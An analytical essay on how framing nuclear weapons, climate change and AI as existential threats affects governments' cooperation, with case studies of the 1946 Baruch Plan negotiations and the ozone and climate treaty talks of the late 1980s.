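# How political framing of existential risks affects governments' willingness to act together

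## What a frame is, and how it could move governments to cooperate

Since 1945 scientists, officials and heads of government have repeatedly described nuclear weapons, climate change and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI) as threats to the survival of humanity and called on states to act together against them. These appeals have had very different results. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, presented a plan for international control of atomic energy as a choice between world peace and world destruction. The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on a plan, and both built nuclear arsenals. In June 1988 a conference of scientists and policymakers in Toronto warned that humanity's changes to the atmosphere could have consequences "second only to a global nuclear war". Four years later governments adopted the UN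 Framework Convention on Climate Change, a binding treaty.

The climate convention was only a partial success. Allan (2017), in *Second Only to Nuclear War*, credits the language of the Toronto conference with putting climate change on states' agendas and helping to create the institutions that still deal with it, but finds that it did not produce strong international action. An alarming appeal can win attention, lead to a signed text, or persuade the states that matter most to accept demanding commitments. One of these outcomes often occurs without the others, so a claim that alarm "worked" is unclear unless the speaker specifies which one is meant.

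A frame is a way of presenting a problem that stresses some of its features (cause, stakes, remedy, timing) over others. A doctor who describes the burns and radiation sickness caused by a nuclear warhead uses a humanitarian frame, which stresses human suffering. A general who warns that the other side is building more warheads uses a race frame, in which the main danger is a rival getting ahead and restraint is therefore a loss. A minister who asks for powers outside ordinary politics uses an emergency frame. All three may be telling the truth, but each leaves different things in the background, which affects the remedy that seems natural to the listener.

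Scholars and politicians use "existential" differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted by Hobson and Corry (2023) in *Existential security*, defined existential risks as hazards that could prematurely wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently ruin most of its potential. Hobson and Corry note that the term has since entered ordinary politics, and that in 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, discussed existential risks with the heads of AI companies. Politicians often mean something looser, such as a threat to one country or to a way of life. Rising seas could end a low-lying island state without threatening the human species, so climate change is literally existential for that state's citizens.

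### Securitization and the decisive moment

The most developed theory of how such language works comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of security scholars around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver. Older studies of security mostly examined whether a threat was real, whereas Wæver's *Securitization and Desecuritization* argues that calling something a security problem is itself an act, like making a promise or naming a ship. A state's representative who does this claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block the threat.

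In their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described this act as telling a story with three parts, which Allan quotes as "existential threat, point of no return, and a possible way out". The Toronto statement fits the pattern closely. The threat was a catastrophe comparable to nuclear war. For the point of no return, the statement warned that without rapid action "now", the problems would become more serious, harder to reverse and more costly. The way out was a 20 percent cut in emissions by 2005.

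Speakers can emphasize different parts of this story. If they emphasize the threat, the result is plain alarm, and if they emphasize the way out, it is closer to a policy proposal. In the decisive-moment frame, they emphasize the point of no return, claiming that the outcome depends on decisions made now and that later will be too late. The Doomsday Clock of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* illustrates this emphasis, with hands set minutes or seconds before a midnight that represents catastrophe. Vuori (2010), in *A Timely Prophet*, reads the resetting of its hands as a long series of attempts to raise or lower the alarm on behalf of the whole world.

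Telling the story is only a securitizing move, a public claim that something threatens the survival of a state, group or species and so justifies exceptional measures. Securitization happens when the relevant audience accepts the claim. *Towards a Theory of Securitization* (Stritzel, 2007) sets out three conditions that Buzan and his co-authors said make acceptance more likely: the speaker follows the form of the story, the speaker has authority with the audience, and the alleged threat has features that make the claim easier to accept. Environmental dangers tend to meet the third condition poorly because they lie in an unspecified and fairly remote future, so the Copenhagen authors thought most of them would stay within normal political debate. A move that fails to securitize an issue may still make it more prominent, which is largely what Allan describes happening with climate change in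 the 1980s.

The theory began with the security of states. Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, extended it to macrosecuritization, in which the thing to be protected is humanity as a whole or another unit larger than a state. They had earlier expected little activity at that level, partly because states easily cast one another as threats and partly because it is hard to find an audience for an appeal on behalf of everyone. Since no world government exists to accept the claim and act on it, the audience that counts is a set of separate governments, each of which can accept the claim, ignore it or make a different one. *Chinese Macrosecuritization*, a book-length study of one such government, traces how China has aligned itself with global security discourses on the Cold War, nuclear weapons and the climate, among others.

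### The collective action problem

Even if every government accepted the frame, they would not automatically cooperate, because they would still face a collective action problem, in which all would gain if all contributed, but each gains by leaving the cost to others. Suppose that ten states can each spend $10 billion on reducing a shared danger, and that each contribution spares every state, including the contributor, $3 billion in expected damage. If all ten pay, each spends $10 billion and avoids $30 billion in damage, for a net gain of $20 billion. But a state that holds back while the other nine pay avoids $27 billion in damage and spends nothing. Whatever the others do, paying costs a state $10 billion and saves it only $3 billion. If every government reasons this way, none pays and each misses out on the $20 billion gain.

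If a speech convinced every government that the danger was twice as bad, each would value every contribution at $6 billion. Each state would then come out $50 billion ahead if all paid, but a government deciding alone would still lose $4 billion by paying. The perceived stakes would have to more than triple from their original level before paying alone made sense. The speech would, however, raise the value of a deal in which each government pays on condition that the others do. A government might accept intrusive inspections for a gain of $50 billion that it would refuse for $20 billion. On this reasoning, alarm helps mainly where a workable agreement is already on offer, or where it moves governments to design one.

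A government's incentive to pay changes if the danger has a threshold, a level of danger or of joint effort at which the outcome changes abruptly. Suppose that a catastrophe will cost each state $100 billion unless at least eight of the ten states pay to prevent it. A government that expects exactly seven others to pay has a strong reason to pay too, while one that expects only four others to pay would waste its money. Expectations about other states therefore matter as much as beliefs about the danger, which is why researchers have built thresholds into laboratory games.

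### Two routes from words to agreements

Framing could change a government's choice by changing public opinion. Voters who hear that survival is at stake may rate the danger higher and press for action, making it politically risky for politicians to ignore them. If a treaty needs a legislature's consent, the same pressure can help get it ratified. Public acceptance may also allow a leader to agree to limits on the country's own industry or weapons that would otherwise be politically impossible.

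The chain from a warning to government cooperation is long and can break early, because people may believe the warning and do nothing. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of the 2026 article *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* on the history of the atomic bomb, discusses survey evidence of this. Many Americans and Russians have thought that nuclear war had a sizable chance of killing them, yet most did not list it among their country's biggest problems. In 1986, Howard Schuman and his colleagues found two reasons: respondents placed nuclear war in the distant future, and they were fatalistic, thinking they could do nothing about it. These surveys recorded what people already thought and did not test the effect of a warning, so they don't show whether alarming speeches cause fatalism or only fail to reduce it. They do suggest that speakers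 who dwell on the threat and say little about the solution neglect what the public most lacks. Allan similarly proposes, without testing the idea, that climate advocates offer images of a solution.

The public route can also fail if people distrust the warning. An audience can check a speaker's claim that this is the last chance to act, and Allan cites the warning of Marieke de Goede and Samuel Randalls that images of climate catastrophe become harder to sustain if the catastrophe does not arrive quickly. Listeners may also suspect the speaker's motive, with some reason if they have seen emergency powers outlast an emergency. Wæver held that those in power can always try to securitize an issue to gain control over it, and that self-serving use of the label is hard to prevent.

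The other route runs between governments and need not involve the public. A warning may change what officials believe about the stakes. Scholars of "epistemic communities", networks of experts who share a body of knowledge, usually hold that scientists influence states by reducing uncertainty. Allan argues that in 1988 scientists influenced states by increasing uncertainty, because a future that nobody could fully predict was more frightening than a forecast of a specific amount of warming.

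A frame may also change what one government believes about another's intentions. A president who has told the nation that its survival depends on a treaty will face some political damage at home for walking away from it, and foreign governments can take that into account. The signal is weak, though, since a government that plans to cheat can give the same speech. Finally, the frame affects which body seems the right one to decide. A risk framed as environmental management seems to belong with environment ministers, while one framed as international security seems to belong with foreign and defence ministries and perhaps with the UN Security Council, where different states hold the power. Wæver saw this as a reason for caution, because talk of security still evokes threat and defence and gives the state the leading role.

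Language about survival can also set governments against each other, because a story about a threat, a point of no return and a way out can be told about humanity or about a single nation. If humanity is in danger, the way out is joint restraint, but if the danger to the nation is a rival that will soon have an unbeatable lead, the way out is to get there first, and the point of no return makes the race more urgent. Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, warned that applying a national security frame could worsen threats to humanity for this reason, and Sears's later dissertation attributed the failure of macrosecuritization to fear of rivals outweighing fear of the shared danger. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the same shift in American AI policy, where the language of national security recasts choices with several legitimate answers as "binary questions of national survival".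 Its examples include companies' submissions to the US government, such as Amazon's, which tied national security to open markets and policies that favour technological dynamism. Such companies have a commercial interest in light regulation, but their use of the frame shows how easily it can be used to argue against restraint.

Fear of losing sovereignty is a separate obstacle. Someone has to decide which exceptional measures to take on humanity's behalf, and weaker states can guess that they will not be the ones deciding. Hobson and Corry worry that the pursuit of existential security could legitimate "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". They point to Bostrom's argument that very dangerous technologies might require pervasive surveillance and pre-emptive policing worldwide. A larger threat can justify more intrusive measures, so a government may reject a speaker's description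 of the threat because it fears the measures that could follow.

### The problem of inference

When a leader warns of catastrophe and a treaty follows, the warning may have helped. But leaders also use alarm to sell a deal they already want, in which case the decision caused the speech. Or a frightening event may have changed both the words and the policy. The events of 1988 show how hard these possibilities are to separate. The United States had its hottest and driest summer since the 1930s, the climate scientist James Hansen testified to Congress about heat waves and droughts, the Toronto conference issued its warning, and in December the UN General Assembly endorsed a new scientific panel on climate change. Allan can rule out a change in the central forecast with some confidence, since it had stayed at about 3°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide since 1979, but the effect of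 the weather is harder to rule out.

Securitization theory does not remove the difficulty. Stritzel points out that researchers often cannot tell which audience matters or exactly when it was persuaded. If they infer persuasion from the fact that governments acted, they cannot then use it to explain the action. Scholars also disagree about what gives a security claim its force. Some say it comes from the utterance, which can create a new situation, while Stritzel says it comes from the speaker's position and the wider context. Vuori (2025), in *Securitization as a context-changing speech act*, still finds the field divided between "philosophical" and "sociological" camps. If Stritzel is right, looking for the effect of the words alone is partly misconceived, because the same sentence has different effects depending on who says it and when.

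Case histories are the best way to find out whether the framing or the decision came first. From diaries, drafts and minutes, a historian can sometimes establish that a government had settled on a treaty before its leader gave the speech, or that an official changed position after hearing it. But the cases are few and differ in many ways at once, and nobody can test what would have happened in 1988 without the comparison to nuclear war. Counts of speeches cover many more countries and years. They show which governments use the language of survival and whether those governments also vote or sign differently, but not whether the speakers meant it or whether the words changed the outcome. The coding is also uncertain. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, observes that national and existential security are often intertwined in nuclear politics,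 so a delegate who speaks of survival may mean the nation's, humanity's or both.

Experiments can test cause and effect because the researcher randomly assigns who faces which danger or reads which message. In laboratory games, the players' decisions cost them real money, and the researcher can vary the threshold or the chance of disaster while holding everything else fixed. But the sums are small, and the players have no voters, armies or industries to consider. Survey experiments can show whether an alarming message changes what people say about a danger or a treaty, usually soon after they read it once and without requiring them to give anything up. These results cover only the start of the public route. Survey experiments cannot show whether a shift of a few points in support would change a ratification vote, and they seldom include the ministers and diplomats on whom the route between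 governments depends.

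## International control of atomic energy, 1945–1946

Scientists began asking for international control of atomic energy before the public knew that a bomb was possible. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the American project and open negotiations, to prevent an arms race. Churchill responded that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". After the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, scientists could make their case publicly. Some thirty of them went to Washington that autumn and campaigned through interviews, articles and radio talks, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies the episode for lessons about technologies such as AI.

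The scientists warned that another major war would wipe out cities, and that the United States could not keep its atomic monopoly for long because the basic science was already public. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime Manhattan Project to build the bomb, usually said the Soviet Union was twenty years from having one. Many scientists expected a Soviet bomb within a few years, and the Soviet Union first tested one in August 1949.

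Their alarm had some effect on policy. Under pressure at home, President Harry Truman accepted the principle of international control before the secretary of state, James Byrnes, had tried to get anything from Moscow in return. In December 1945 Byrnes and the British and Soviet foreign ministers agreed that the UN should set up an Atomic Energy Commission. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviet Union's only change to the American proposal was to make the Commission answer to the Security Council on security matters. As a permanent member of the Council, the Soviet Union could veto its decisions.

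Byrnes then asked Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, to work out a policy. Acheson's committee relied on consultants led by David Lilienthal, an experienced public administrator, with the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer guiding them on the science. The Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946 argued that inspectors alone could not police national atomic industries. It proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant with military potential. The authority would spread these plants among many countries so that no state would hold them all if the system collapsed. The consultants also hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another isotope to make it useless for weapons. Groves and several scientists soon attacked the idea as impractical, and it has never worked as hoped. The consultants left out penalties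 to avoid suggesting that they distrusted the Soviet Union.

No government was seriously considering comparable controls on any other weapon. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the report's favourable reception partly to fear of the bomb, but also to the recent experience of a terrible war, a wave of new international institutions and the scientists' prestige.

### The American and Soviet plans

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier who had advised several presidents, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson–Lilienthal report and altered it. On 14 June 1946 he told the Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", a biblical expression for the living and the dead. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), as the speech is titled, is built around this choice and has all three parts of the story that the Copenhagen School would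 describe half a century later. The threat was a weapon against which no adequate defence existed, and the way out was an international authority. Baruch expressed the point of no return with the words "Now, if ever, is the time to act for the common good."

Under the plan, states would give up control of any atomic activity that could threaten world security. The Authority would own or manage those activities, and license and inspect all other atomic activities. It would have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives, and governments would have to let its staff move freely on their territory. This arrangement would make cheating easier to spot. If only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, finding one run by a state would prove a violation, and inspectors would not have to guess what the state intended.

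Baruch's most controversial addition was punishment without a veto. States would fix penalties in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. Baruch defended this by saying, "The bomb does not wait upon debate. To delay may be to die." He estimated that a state that seized a plant might build a bomb within twelve months, which was too short a time for long discussions. He was using the decisive-moment frame to support the demand that the Soviet Union objected to most.

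The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share its knowledge only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place. But one of the Authority's earliest tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium, including Soviet deposits. Zaidi and Dafoe call this sequence a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could learn Soviet secrets and then abandon the process before giving up anything important.

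Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, states would sign a convention against making or using atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws to punish violations within six. Only the United States had any stocks. Measures to check compliance would come later, and the veto would stay. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reports that at the end of July Gromyko told a committee that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that the only real guarantee was cooperation between nations. Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*, from the same month, records the Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, replying that thirty countries had signed a protocol against gas and bacterial warfare in 1925, but all the major states had gone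 on researching both.

Calling atomic weapons a threat to all humanity did not settle which government should take the first large risk, and each wanted the other to take it. If the Soviet Union opened its territory to inspectors and the United States then kept its bombs, the Soviets would have exposed their mines and factories to a nuclear-armed rival. If the United States destroyed its bombs and the Soviet Union then built some in secret, the Soviet Union would hold the monopoly.

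### The vote and the end of the talks

The negotiators changed their positions less than their speeches suggested, though the Soviet position did shift. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* traces this shift using cables between Stalin and the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Molotov that their side appeared to oppose all verification. In early November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. By the end of the year Gromyko had agreed that these bodies could make everyday decisions by majority vote, but the Soviet position still included a veto over punishments.

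On 30 December the Commission adopted a report based on Baruch's principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, published in the *New York Herald Tribune*, Kihss (1946) described the result as a triumph for the American plan. But the vote bound no government, and the report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In March 1947 the Council asked for a second report. The Department of Energy considers the plan to have been dead by early 1947, although token debate continued into 1948. The UN dissolved the Commission in 1952, according to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*.

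Baruch drew attention to his plan and won the vote by a wide margin, but he did not obtain a treaty or any commitment from the Soviet Union, the other state whose restraint mattered most.

### Who believed the warning

Whether the survival frame failed depends on whether the people with power ever accepted it. The scientists and the consultants behind the Acheson–Lilienthal report did, and Zaidi and Dafoe find every sign that the consultants thought their plan could work. Truman's view is less clear. He was interested enough to let officials draft a proposal, but lost interest by mid-1946, after deciding that concessions could not restrain Soviet foreign policy. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by then his administration was continuing the talks only for propaganda. Historians now think Baruch was weakly committed to international control, if at all. He and his team thought their plan was the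 most the United States could safely offer, and they preferred no deal to a weaker one because without a deal the country would keep its lead.

Baruch's speech presented the bomb as both a danger to humanity and an American asset. He called it a terror that threatened everyone, but a few minutes later he said that before a country gives up "any winning weapons it must have more than words to reassure it". He added that the country must also have protection against other illegal weapons, and perhaps even against war itself.

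There is even less sign of belief on the Soviet side. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The cables show that he and Molotov followed the UN talks closely, but the Wilson Center's account warns against reading this as a wish for agreement. The two men wanted to deny Washington any political gain from its atomic monopoly, which gave them reason to offer a respectable alternative whether or not they expected anyone to accept it. Historians have much less evidence about Soviet thinking than American, so judgements about Stalin's beliefs are less secure.

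The speech of June 1946 suggests that officials can put the language of human survival into policy without changing what they want. It is a poor test of what happens when leaders sincerely believe that humanity's survival is at stake, because its speaker was lukewarm, the American government was losing interest and the main foreign audience was already building the weapon.

### Three explanations

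The political scientist Nathan Sears developed a theory of "macrosecuritisation failure" to explain why great powers do not deal effectively with existential risks. A colleague who heard Sears present the theory describes it in Global Policy's *Two meetings*. According to the theory, great powers fail because they fear one another more than they fear the shared danger. Sears thought this the wrong priority. In a passage that Lewis-Jones quotes, he argued that the age of existential threats "challenges the established truth about the primacy of national security".

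Much of the record supports the theory. In January 1946 Groves told Congress that the only alternatives were an enforceable agreement or American supremacy, and that if the world was to have atomic weapons, "we must have the best, the biggest and the most". American support for control fell with each sign of Soviet hostility. In February 1946 news broke of Soviet spies in the atomic programme, and the diplomat George Kennan sent Washington the "Long Telegram", which argued against cooperation with Moscow. The United States was also demobilizing its conventional forces quickly and feared the Soviet troops in Europe, so it would not give up the bomb without firm controls.

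However, rivalry did not always work against cooperation. Byrnes first hoped that the bomb would help in bargaining with the Soviet Union, and came to support international control after finding that it didn't. The secretary of war, Henry Stimson, had wanted Moscow to liberalize its domestic rule in return for atomic cooperation, but dropped this demand in September 1945, partly because the bomb worried him more. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that his approaching retirement made an idealistic policy less risky for him. Sears's theory explains the final result better than it explains why the United States made such a radical offer while it had a monopoly.

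Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, look for a deeper cause in how governments think about time. They argue that sovereign states depend on the idea that the world of states will continue indefinitely and that each state can look after itself within it. A warning that humanity may destroy itself treats humanity's time as finite and, if taken seriously, weakens the case for sovereignty. People who work for states therefore tend to "eternalize" the danger, reinterpreting it as something humanity can live with forever.

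Uchaev and Kvartalnov's earlier article, *Is Nuclear Anarchy Sustainable?* (2023), draws two testable predictions from the theory: people who grasp that humanity's time could run out will try to limit sovereignty, and states that keep their sovereignty will deny the danger or look for a technical way out. One of their main examples of the first is the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which referred to protecting mankind and proposed a powerful authority above the states. But they concede that the passages they quote do not mention extinction or the survival of humanity, which makes the link to the idea that humanity's time could run out less direct. They contrast the report with the humanitarian campaign behind the later treaty banning nuclear weapons, which puts less emphasis on extinction and leaves sovereignty largely intact.

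Some officials in 1945 and 1946 treated the bomb as one more weapon. American army planners thought it could help slow a Soviet advance, and Groves shocked a public hearing by saying that an atomic war would "only" cause 40 million American casualties. But denaturing, the boldest technical hope of the period, came from the people who wanted to limit sovereignty, contrary to what the theory predicts. Officials also had a simpler reason to doubt that the bomb could end humanity, because the United States had only about seven bombs at the end of 1946 and scientists did not describe nuclear winter until the 1980s. Gromyko's defence of sovereignty fits the theory, but a government that expected a hostile majority to outvote it would have defended sovereignty anyway. The habit of thinking in terms of permanence and the fear of a rival lead to the same behaviour here, so we cannot tell from the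 record how much the habit added.

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) offers a third explanation. When the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it endangered all humanity and whether it called for extraordinary measures. Many scientists and some politicians thought that it did both, Truman was half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered international control. By the time the danger was widely recognized, governments had built strategies and institutions around the weapon, and removing it had become difficult. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology becomes harder to control as its effects become clearer. The article gives another reason the bomb has persisted. If nuclear weapons make major wars rarer but far more destructive, the people alive now get most of the benefit and leave much of the risk to later generations.

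The early disagreement over how long the American monopoly would last is well documented, and secrecy made it worse. Groves could dismiss critics by citing facts they were not allowed to know, and his forecast of a long monopoly helped persuade Truman. Even Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 to learn how few bombs the country had, while military planners had drawn up a war plan that assumed 196. These forecasts mattered because an official who expected a twenty-year lead had much less reason to bargain than one who expected a Soviet bomb by 1949.

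Lock-in explains later events better than it explains those of 1946. With about seven bombs and no air bases properly equipped to use them, the United States had little hardware to give up in 1946. By 1959 the two superpowers had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons between them, along with strategies and armed services that depended on them. Disagreement about the danger doesn't explain every change of mind either. Oppenheimer had done as much as anyone to design international control and had no doubt about what the bomb could do, but in 1947 he asked Baruch's successor to withdraw from the negotiations because he no longer thought the Soviet Union could be trusted. His reversal is the strongest single piece of evidence in this case for Sears's emphasis on rivalry.

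### Whether better terms would have helped

Critics at the time faulted the plan's terms more than its rhetoric. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, argued in September 1946 that the fight over the veto was pointless, because if a state broke the treaty, the others could respond as they saw fit, even by going to war, and no Security Council vote could stop them. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann made similar objections. Baruch had thus risked the negotiations over a clause that offended the Soviet government and added little to American security.

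The arrangements for moving from one stage to the next were a more serious problem. In *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*, Gromyko (1946) sent Moscow the text of a resolution that Baruch had introduced on 5 December, under which the Commission would decide when each stage was complete. Ten of the Commission's twelve members sided with Baruch that month, so Soviet officials could reasonably fear that a friendly majority would let Washington put off disarmament. They could find such terms unattractive even if they believed atomic war would be a catastrophe.

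The terms of the Baruch Plan gave the Soviet Union good reasons to refuse it, but the Soviet Union would probably have refused gentler terms too. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan, which critics of Baruch preferred, also let the United States keep making bombs until the new authority existed, and it would have put even more of the Soviet atomic industry under international ownership. In October 1946 the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies "without any interference or control from the outside". Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Neither remark is conclusive, because Sobolev may have been bargaining and Gromyko was recalling events from long before. But both are consistent with Stalin's decision to start a crash programme, and Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the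 failure had more than enough causes.

### A frightened public that wanted no concessions

Baruch assured the Commission that the public was on its side and wanted "an international law with teeth in it". The polls of Americans that Zaidi and Dafoe collected give a different picture. In September 1945 about 70 percent did not want to share the bomb's secret with other countries, even though 90 percent expected other countries to build one soon. In October only 17 percent favoured control through the UN Security Council, while 67 percent liked the idea of the powers agreeing never to use atomic bombs in war. Such an agreement would have required no inspectors and no foreign ownership of American plants, and it was closer to Gromyko's proposal than to Baruch's. Pollsters asked these questions months before either plan existed, so the answers show what people were inclined to accept, not what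 they thought of the plans.

Much of the public believed in a "secret", a recipe that would give the bomb to whoever learned it. Scientists spent months explaining, with little success, that the real obstacles were industrial. People who feared the bomb and believed in the secret naturally wanted to guard it, and support for military control of atomic energy at home grew after the spy stories of February 1946. In a 1947 poll, a majority thought that atomic bombs made war less likely, yet a majority was also willing to start an atomic war.

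Public pressure helped push Truman into accepting the principle of international control, and it later made officials reluctant to be seen abandoning the talks. But politicians could satisfy this pressure by negotiating and, if the talks failed, blaming the Soviet Union, as some of Truman's advisers hoped to do. A week after Baruch's speech, a writer in The Spectator (1946), a British weekly, granted that there had been room for "one more great speech" on the bomb, then asked for a truce so that governments could make a close factual study of how to control it. Baruch kept watching the polls, and by September he was worrying about even the smallest drop in support for his proposals. He had told Americans that their safety depended on abolishing the veto, which left him little room to compromise on that demand.

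## The ozone layer and the climate, 1985–1992

Forty years after the Baruch Plan, governments negotiated at almost the same time over the thinning of the ozone layer and over global warming from carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases. The ozone layer is a band of gas high above the ground that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Scientists presented both problems as threats to the whole planet. The ozone talks led to a treaty that has ended almost all production of the chemicals responsible, while the climate talks led to a treaty that did not require any country to cut its emissions by a fixed amount.

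*The Changing Atmosphere*, the 1988 Toronto conference statement that the United Nations circulated to its members, warned about ozone and climate together. It compared humanity's whole "experiment" with the atmosphere, including the damage to the ozone layer, with nuclear war. It proposed a 20 percent cut in carbon dioxide emissions and called on governments to eliminate nearly all emissions of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by 2000. Within two years, governments agreed to eliminate those chemicals, but by 1992 they had still not agreed to the carbon dioxide cut.

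### American alarm and European doubt

Chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the 1930s. The compounds are neither flammable nor toxic, and manufacturers put them in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, where radiation breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. Researchers had suggested in 1971 that losing 1 percent of the ozone layer would cause 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year.

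The American public reacted quickly to the warning. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, a comparison of the ozone and climate treaties, the legal scholar Sunstein (2007) reports that consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1978 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs in nonessential sprays. Sunstein gives two reasons why the public responded: skin cancer is easy to picture, and giving up a spray can is hardly a sacrifice.

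Most Europeans paid less attention, and European companies exported CFCs on a large scale. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told the US Senate in testimony titled *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, relied largely on data and arguments from a few producers, such as Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) and France's Atochem. He said American negotiators once came across an official Community instruction drafted on Atochem's letterhead. Benedick was describing his opponents, but Sunstein also finds that ICI heavily influenced the British government. Having so few producers made it easier for industry to organize against a treaty, but it also meant that a change of mind at a handful of companies could remove much of the resistance.

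In 1985 American officials made their warnings more severe, citing a new theory that ozone concentrations might suddenly collapse. European leaders accused them of "scare-mongering" and continued to reject controls. The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which governments signed that March, set out shared aims but did not require cuts in CFCs. *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, an article from the Geneva science-diplomacy foundation GESDA, quotes the scholar Najam as saying that such a convention starts as "an empty shell" for later agreements, called protocols, to fill.

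### The discovery of the ozone hole

Two months later, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about 40 percent since the 1960s. Benedick explains that the chlorine level over Antarctica had tripled without any visible effect on ozone. Ozone began to collapse only when chlorine passed about two parts per billion, a threshold nobody had expected. American and Japanese satellites had not alerted scientists to the loss because their computers automatically rejected such low readings as errors.

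The British paper contained a simple graph and described ozone "depletion". NASA then produced more striking pictures, as Grevsmühl and Briday (2023) recount in *Satellite images as tools of visual diplomacy*. Its scientists turned 140,000 daily measurements into maps by joining points of equal value and giving each range a bright, arbitrary colour. The maps appeared to show a hole the size of a continent, although the ozone there had only thinned. The press was publishing the maps by late 1985, and scientists later showed them to senators and diplomats. The news became a worldwide sensation and, according to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, led to rumours of blind sheep.

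Historians disagree about how much the hole influenced the treaty. Benedick maintained that the negotiators deliberately ignored it because no theory could yet explain it. If they had relied on it, contradictory evidence from Antarctica could have put the whole negotiation at risk. Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, found the written records consistent with Benedick's account, and Militello, in *The Battle of Montreal* (2019), also thinks the discovery's effect on the talks has been overestimated. Grevsmühl and Briday reply that the images reached the negotiators anyway. Robert Watson, the NASA scientist who led the international ozone assessment, later told an interviewer that the hole's size and yearly return had made an impression on the delegates, especially those from the European Community.

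Both accounts may be right, because delegates could have felt more urgency without citing the hole in their arguments. But the evidence that the images changed minds comes largely from later recollections, including those of Watson, who had promoted the maps. The Community still wanted only a freeze on CFCs in 1987, nearly two years after the images began to circulate. The images may have made it harder to reject an agreement altogether, but they did not persuade European governments to propose deep cuts.

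### What the United States stood to gain

The American government was divided. The White House budget office doubted the need for strict controls on ozone-depleting chemicals, while the EPA wanted them. In 1987 the Senate voted 80 to 2 to ask President Ronald Reagan to seek an immediate freeze, a prompt cut of at least half and eventually the virtual elimination of the chemicals. According to Benedick, whom Sunstein quotes, a major breakthrough came when the president's Council of Economic Advisers calculated that preventing deaths from skin cancer was worth far more than the controls would cost.

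The EPA estimated that carrying out the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits, in 1985 dollars. If the United States made the same cuts alone, the cost would be the same and the benefits would still be $1,373 billion, about 65 times the cost. On these figures, the United States would gain by acting even if no other country did, and would gain much more if others joined, so it did not face the usual collective action problem.

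These estimates depended on projections of skin cancer up to the year 2165, and Sunstein grants that the EPA may have had an interest in making the agreement look desirable. But no systematic study at the time found the treaty to be against American interests, which was what mattered politically. The estimates also make it hard to separate the effect of the framing from the effect of the costs, because skin cancer was the harm that people found easiest to imagine, and preventing it accounted for much of the benefit that the economists counted.

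American industry began to change its position in 1986. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, supported an international freeze and later promised to phase out production. Sunstein suggests several motives, including progress on substitutes, concern about public relations and the modest profitability of CFCs. Militello describes a similar turn by the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a group of about 500 American producers and users founded in 1980 to fight regulation. American companies already had to obey the ban on CFC sprays, so a treaty would put their foreign competitors under similar rules. The American companies also had more reason to invest in substitutes if the whole world was going to need them.

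### A treaty that made it costly to stay out

On 16 September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer. The Americans had proposed a cut of 95 percent and the Europeans a freeze. They settled on halving CFCs by the end of the 1990s and freezing halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers.

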